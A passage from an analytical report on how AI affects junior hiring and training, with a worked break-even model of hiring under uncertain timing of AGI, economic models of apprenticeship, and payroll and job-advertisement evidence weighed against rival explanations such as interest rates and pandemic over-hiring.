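Shih worries more about young people than about firms running out of senior staff, but she gives a reason why firms might run out. She says that to use AI well, a person needs enough experience to review and correct its output, and that a beginner who merely passes on its answer adds nothing. If that stays true, firms will need experienced people for as long as anyone has to check AI's work, and somebody will have to give them that experience. She also expects many more software engineers, who will take over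 work in law, marketing and accounting.

A third approach is to change what juniors do. Hale (2026) reports in *Top Goldman Sachs executive says new workers will be managing 'virtual army'* that the executive expects new employees to manage AI from the day they start. This keeps the entry-level job but requires the judgement that Shih says beginners lack.

### A worked hiring decision

Suppose that for three years a junior costs a firm $50,000 a year more than their work is worth, and that for the next nine years they earn the firm $40,000 a year more than a senior's salary. Without AGI, the firm loses $150,000 and then makes $360,000, a net gain of $210,000.

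Now suppose that AGI has the same chance, h, of arriving in each year, and that it ends both the costs and the returns. With s = 1 − h, the expected gain in thousands of dollars is:

gain = 40 × (s^3 + s^4 + … + s^11) − 50 × (1 + s + s^2)

| Median arrival of AGI | h | Expected gain from hiring |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 29% | −$64,000 |
| 4 years | 16% | −$9,000 |
| 5 years | 13% | $14,000 |
| 10 years | 7% | $85,000 |
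| 20 years | 3% | $139,000 |

Hiring breaks even when h is about 15%, which gives a median of a little over four years until AGI arrives. This is shorter than the almost seven years the firm needs to recover its money because the median doesn't reflect the size of the gains and losses. The firm can gain up to $210,000 if AGI arrives late, but loses only part of the $150,000 if AGI arrives in the first year or two, because it then stops paying.

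A manager who accepts Hassabis's October forecast of AGI in two to three years should therefore not hire a junior. Hiring is narrowly worthwhile for a manager who accepts the Metaculus date of 2032. The hypothetical forecaster introduced at the beginning, who gives AGI a 56% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, would expect to gain about $65,000 from hiring.

These results assume that the firm replaces its seniors as soon as AGI exists, but most firms would take longer. If replacement takes five years, hiring a junior gains the firm more than $50,000 even when the median forecast for AGI is only two years away. The junior finishes training and then has at least three years to repay most of the cost before being replaced. An executive who expects AGI in 2029 but knows that the company is slow to adopt new systems therefore has a good reason to keep hiring juniors.

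Other changes also move the break-even point a long way:

| Change to the example | Median at which hiring breaks even |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4 years |
| AI halves the yearly cost of training, to $25,000 | 2.3 years |
| AI does most of the junior's work, so the yearly cost rises to $90,000 | 14 years |
| The same, but AI also doubles what a senior earns the firm, to $80,000 | 3.9 years |
| Each year, 15% of trained employees leave for other firms | 11 years |
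| The firm wants a 10% annual return on its money | 11 years |

Junior hiring could collapse even without AGI, because AI that does junior work without replacing seniors can raise the cost of training. Suppose the $50,000 cost of training is the difference between the $110,000 a year a junior costs and the $60,000 their work is worth. If an agent can do two-thirds of that work for almost nothing, the junior's contribution falls to $20,000 and the cost of training rises to $90,000. The firm still needs seniors as much as before, but it now loses money by training a junior to become one unless AGI is more than 14 years away.

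The last change in the table matters to almost every company. A firm that wants a 10% return would turn down this junior even with a ten-year median, so the forecast only partly explains the decision.

The example also covers only one junior. A firm with no trainees would be very short of seniors if AGI came late, so its first trainee is worth more than its tenth. Unless the firm is nearly certain about the date, it would probably do better to reduce junior hiring than to stop it.

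### Why each firm may train too few

Suppose the median is ten years and 15% of trained employees leave each year. The firm's expected return falls from $225,000 to $138,000, which doesn't quite cover its expected training cost of $140,000. The people who leave still do valuable work elsewhere, so the total gain is still $85,000, but other firms get some of it, and so do the workers if their pay rises. Every firm might be better off if all of them trained, but each would rather hire people others have trained.

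The economist Gary Becker explained that firms won't pay to teach skills that are just as useful to a competitor. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* describes how firms have got around this by having juniors do profitable work while they learn. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, so it recovers the cost of training before the associate can leave. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses that income.

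Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, turn this bargain into a model. The junior has no money to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later, so the junior pays with cheap work. AI makes basic work worthless, which raises the level a junior must reach to be of any use. It can also make a fully trained person more productive, which gives the junior more to learn. They find that training stays at least as profitable as before AI if:

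output of a fully trained person ÷ output of a novice who can just outperform AI > e ≈ 2.72

A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. A trained person produces C a year, and the trainee works unpaid for T years. The firm has to teach gradually, because a trainee who knew everything on the first day would leave. If people discount future money at a rate r a year, the trainee will stay if the value of what they could already produce elsewhere grows at r. Output then rises from C × e^(−rT) at the start to C at the end, and the present value of the work the firm receives is C × T × e^(−rT). This is largest when T = 1/r. With r at 10%, training lasts ten years, and the trainee begins at C ÷ e, or about 37% of a senior's output.

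The firm can keep this schedule while AI working alone produces less than 37% of C. If AI produces half of C, the trainee has to start at half of C and training shrinks to about seven years, but the firm's profit drops by only 6%. If AI produces 83% of C, training lasts less than two years and profit drops by 59%. In this version, AI producing slightly more than 37% of C does little harm, and the bargain collapses only when AI gets close to a senior's level. In practice it would fail sooner, because firms also pay for recruitment and seniors' time.

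Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) suggests that managers could use the same ratio to decide whether to hire, by comparing what a highly trained person produces with AI to what AI produces alone. If the ratio is too low, Rayo's possible remedies include trainees accepting lower pay for longer after training, government grants or loans, and universities teaching more general principles so that graduates start above AI's level. Either the trainee or the taxpayer has to cover the cost of each remedy.

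*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) shows that training can get worse even if no junior loses a job. In the model, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts, and each novice becomes as skilled as the expert they worked with. The economy grows because the best experts each train several novices, which spreads the best methods. Suppose an excellent software architect has eight juniors, and AI agents take over enough work that she needs only four. The other four find jobs with a mediocre architect who could never attract juniors before. All eight still have work, but the next generation has four excellent architects instead of eight, so fewer people in the generation after that learn from an excellent one.

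The displaced juniors would pay to stay with the better architect, but they can't borrow against their future earnings, and their wages can't fall below zero. This assumption fits an unpaid apprentice better than a junior developer, who could accept a pay cut. AI could also have the opposite effect. If it halves the time the architect spends supervising each project, the architect can run two projects instead of one, with four juniors on each, and keep all eight. Ide thinks the early evidence looks more like displacement, but he relies on anecdotes for where the displaced graduates go, and employment statistics would not show this problem at all.

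### Young workers on American payrolls

The best-known evidence that firms are already hiring fewer beginners comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared age groups within each group.

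Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The same shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment at ages 35 to 49 in the most exposed jobs rose by about 10%.

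Employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell mostly because firms hired fewer of them. Those already in these jobs became no more likely to leave or be dismissed. Base pay hardly changed, so firms weren't offering juniors less money in return for training. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising.

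The ADP payroll sample isn't typical of the country. In a large government survey, the gap in job growth between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was only about 2 percentage points, and could have been zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. But the two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP data. Most of the jobs this report covers are in those industries.

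Two other government sources show a similar decline. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the monthly household survey up to September 2026. The number of young people in exposed jobs hardly changed, but their employment in those jobs fell by 12% to 13% relative to other jobs and to older workers. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule* (2026) cites Tucker, a Census Bureau researcher who found a 12.4% decline at ages 22 to 24 in administrative records.

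### Firms that adopted AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, tested whether the firms that use AI are the ones that hire fewer juniors, which comparing occupations can't show. They used LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements covering about 65 million people at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for somebody to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, or 3.7% of the total, and they employed about 16% of the people.

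In Hosseini and Lichtinger's updated results from May 2026, junior employment at firms that adopted generative AI moved in parallel with junior employment at other firms from 2015 to 2022. It began to fall at the adopters in early 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than at the other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. When Hosseini and Lichtinger instead measured from the advertisement that first identified each firm as an adopter, junior employment began to fall about two quarters after the advertisement and was 8% lower after eight quarters. Slower hiring explained most of the decline.

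This decline, like the slowdown in job finding, began before AI could do much of a developer's job. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to do soon, though they can't test this directly with their data. If they are right, firms that overestimated AI's progress may start hiring juniors again.

Later reports from 2026 mostly agree that hiring has shifted towards experienced people. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites data from the job site Indeed showing that American advertisements for entry-level jobs fell by 7.5% in the year to May, while those for senior jobs rose by 14.7%. Stan (2026) reports in *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds* that startups built around AI hire 15% fewer entry-level employees than comparable ones. Huxiu reports research by MIT and Microsoft which found that firms that adopted the coding assistant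 GitHub Copilot early hired about 40% fewer junior software engineers. But Fortune (2026) reports international data from the consultancy PwC showing that the number of early-career jobs is still growing, though their share of hiring is shrinking.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and offshoring

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and the increase could have hurt young office workers at about the same time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the jobs most exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs such as construction. Controlling for this sensitivity left the decline in the most exposed group almost unchanged at 18%. Their measure of sensitivity is weak for this purpose, because it predates 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested the same idea on firms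 and found no sign that juniors at firms that adopted AI react differently to interest-rate changes. Tucker, who found the decline in the Census records, attributes up to a quarter of it to interest rates, which would leave at least 9 of the 12.4 percentage points. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked, so interest rates probably explain a minor part of it.

Over-hiring is a stronger rival explanation in software. Exposed jobs boomed in the pandemic, and some of the later decline was a return to normal. In the payroll data, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, which was over by November 2022, and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still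 find the pattern when they leave out technology firms or computer occupations.

Excluding technology shows that something is happening in other sectors, but it doesn't explain why young developers are struggling. Figures from the investment firm SignalFire are more useful for that question because they start in 2019, before the boom. Fortune (2025) reported that new graduates had fallen from 15% of hires at the largest technology companies to 7%. By late 2026, according to Huxiu, twelve large companies were hiring about 65% fewer beginners than in 2019, but only 25% fewer people overall. If hiring had simply returned to normal, graduate hiring would have gone back to its 2019 level, not far below it, though firms that had hired too many people might still need several years of low hiring to correct the mistake.

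Offshoring is the least directly tested explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at jobs that are hard to do remotely, such as bank teller and receptionist, and found that young people also did worse in the ones more exposed to AI. Firms can't easily move these jobs abroad, so offshoring can't explain the whole pattern. But it could explain part of the decline for junior developers, whose work is easy to send abroad.

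Remote work is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand* (Cerina, Nobili and Rosso, 2026) found that advertisements for junior jobs fell much more than those for senior jobs in exposed occupations, but the gap opened in 2021 and 2022 and its trend didn't change when ChatGPT appeared. Differences in how easily people could do the jobs remotely explained the effect that a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed to ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payrolls instead of advertisements and found that accounting for remote work reduced their estimate only from 18% to 15%. The payroll result deserves somewhat more weight because employers can advertise jobs they never fill, but the disagreement isn't settled.

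Any general slowdown in hiring also hurts young workers most. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) notes that some economists think this explains part of the apparent effect of AI. Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 people aged 22 to 25. About 250 of them turn 26 each year, so firms must hire 250 more to keep the number steady. If they hire only 200, the group shrinks by 5% although nobody has lost a job. A group in their forties would hardly shrink, because few of them are new hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap is similar in jobs that don't require a degree, where people start work younger and a hiring slowdown should affect this age group less.

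Adjusting for education changes the result most. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the decline in the most exposed group, from 18% to 9%. If graduates are struggling for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, 9% is closer to the truth. But if AI mainly replaces the knowledge that universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect.

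The timing also suggests several causes. When the same three economists controlled for everything that affected a whole firm at once, in a February note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the decline became statistically clear only in 2024, so they think other factors contributed to the earlier part. These estimates have since become more sensitive to how the economists process the data. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule* reports that early-career employment also fell in Denmark, but not especially at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. AI is probably one reason American firms are hiring fewer juniors, and its share seems to have grown since 2024, but the estimates are too uncertain to quantify it.

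### What juniors learn when they work with AI

Cheaper training could preserve junior jobs, but only if juniors who work with AI still learn. *AI is replacing today's junior-level employees* (KenBlockRI, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 52 mostly junior software engineers had to learn an unfamiliar programming tool, and only one group could use AI. On a test afterwards, the engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average, against 67% for the others. The difference was largest in debugging, which developers need to check an agent's work. The experiment was small and covered a single tool, so it can't show whether the difference would last over a three-year apprenticeship.

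People who already have a skill can lose it as well. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study of doctors who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found such growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. That would worry a firm that expects its seniors to catch an agent's mistakes.

How much juniors learn from an agent depends largely on how they use it. A junior at the online shop could tell an agent to repair the discount code, then submit whatever it wrote. Or they could ask the agent why the code failed, write the repair themselves and have the agent criticise it, as a patient senior would. The junior learns far more the second way, but it takes longer, and a manager who measures how many faults the team fixes each week will discourage it.

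Slower learning could cancel the savings from cheaper training. In the hiring example, halving the yearly cost lowered the break-even median from 4.4 years to 2.3. If juniors also need five years instead of three to become useful seniors, the median rises back to 4.3 years.

Students are also responding to the weak market for juniors. Enrollment in American undergraduate computer and information science programs fell more than 12% in the fall of 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, these programs lost 18% of their undergraduates and 27% of their graduate students, while total undergraduate enrollment rose slightly. The drop in enrollment can't have caused the fall in junior employment up to June 2026, because the missing students would still have been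 at university.

Most students who started in 2026 will look for work around 2030, so they had to guess what firms would want four years later. If AGI comes late, a firm that stopped hiring juniors in 2027 and starts again in 2030 will find fewer graduates and fewer people with three years' experience. Those who do graduate will have fewer competitors because classes will be smaller. If entry-level jobs fall by 19% and the number of graduates by 18%, each graduate's chance of getting an entry-level job hardly changes.
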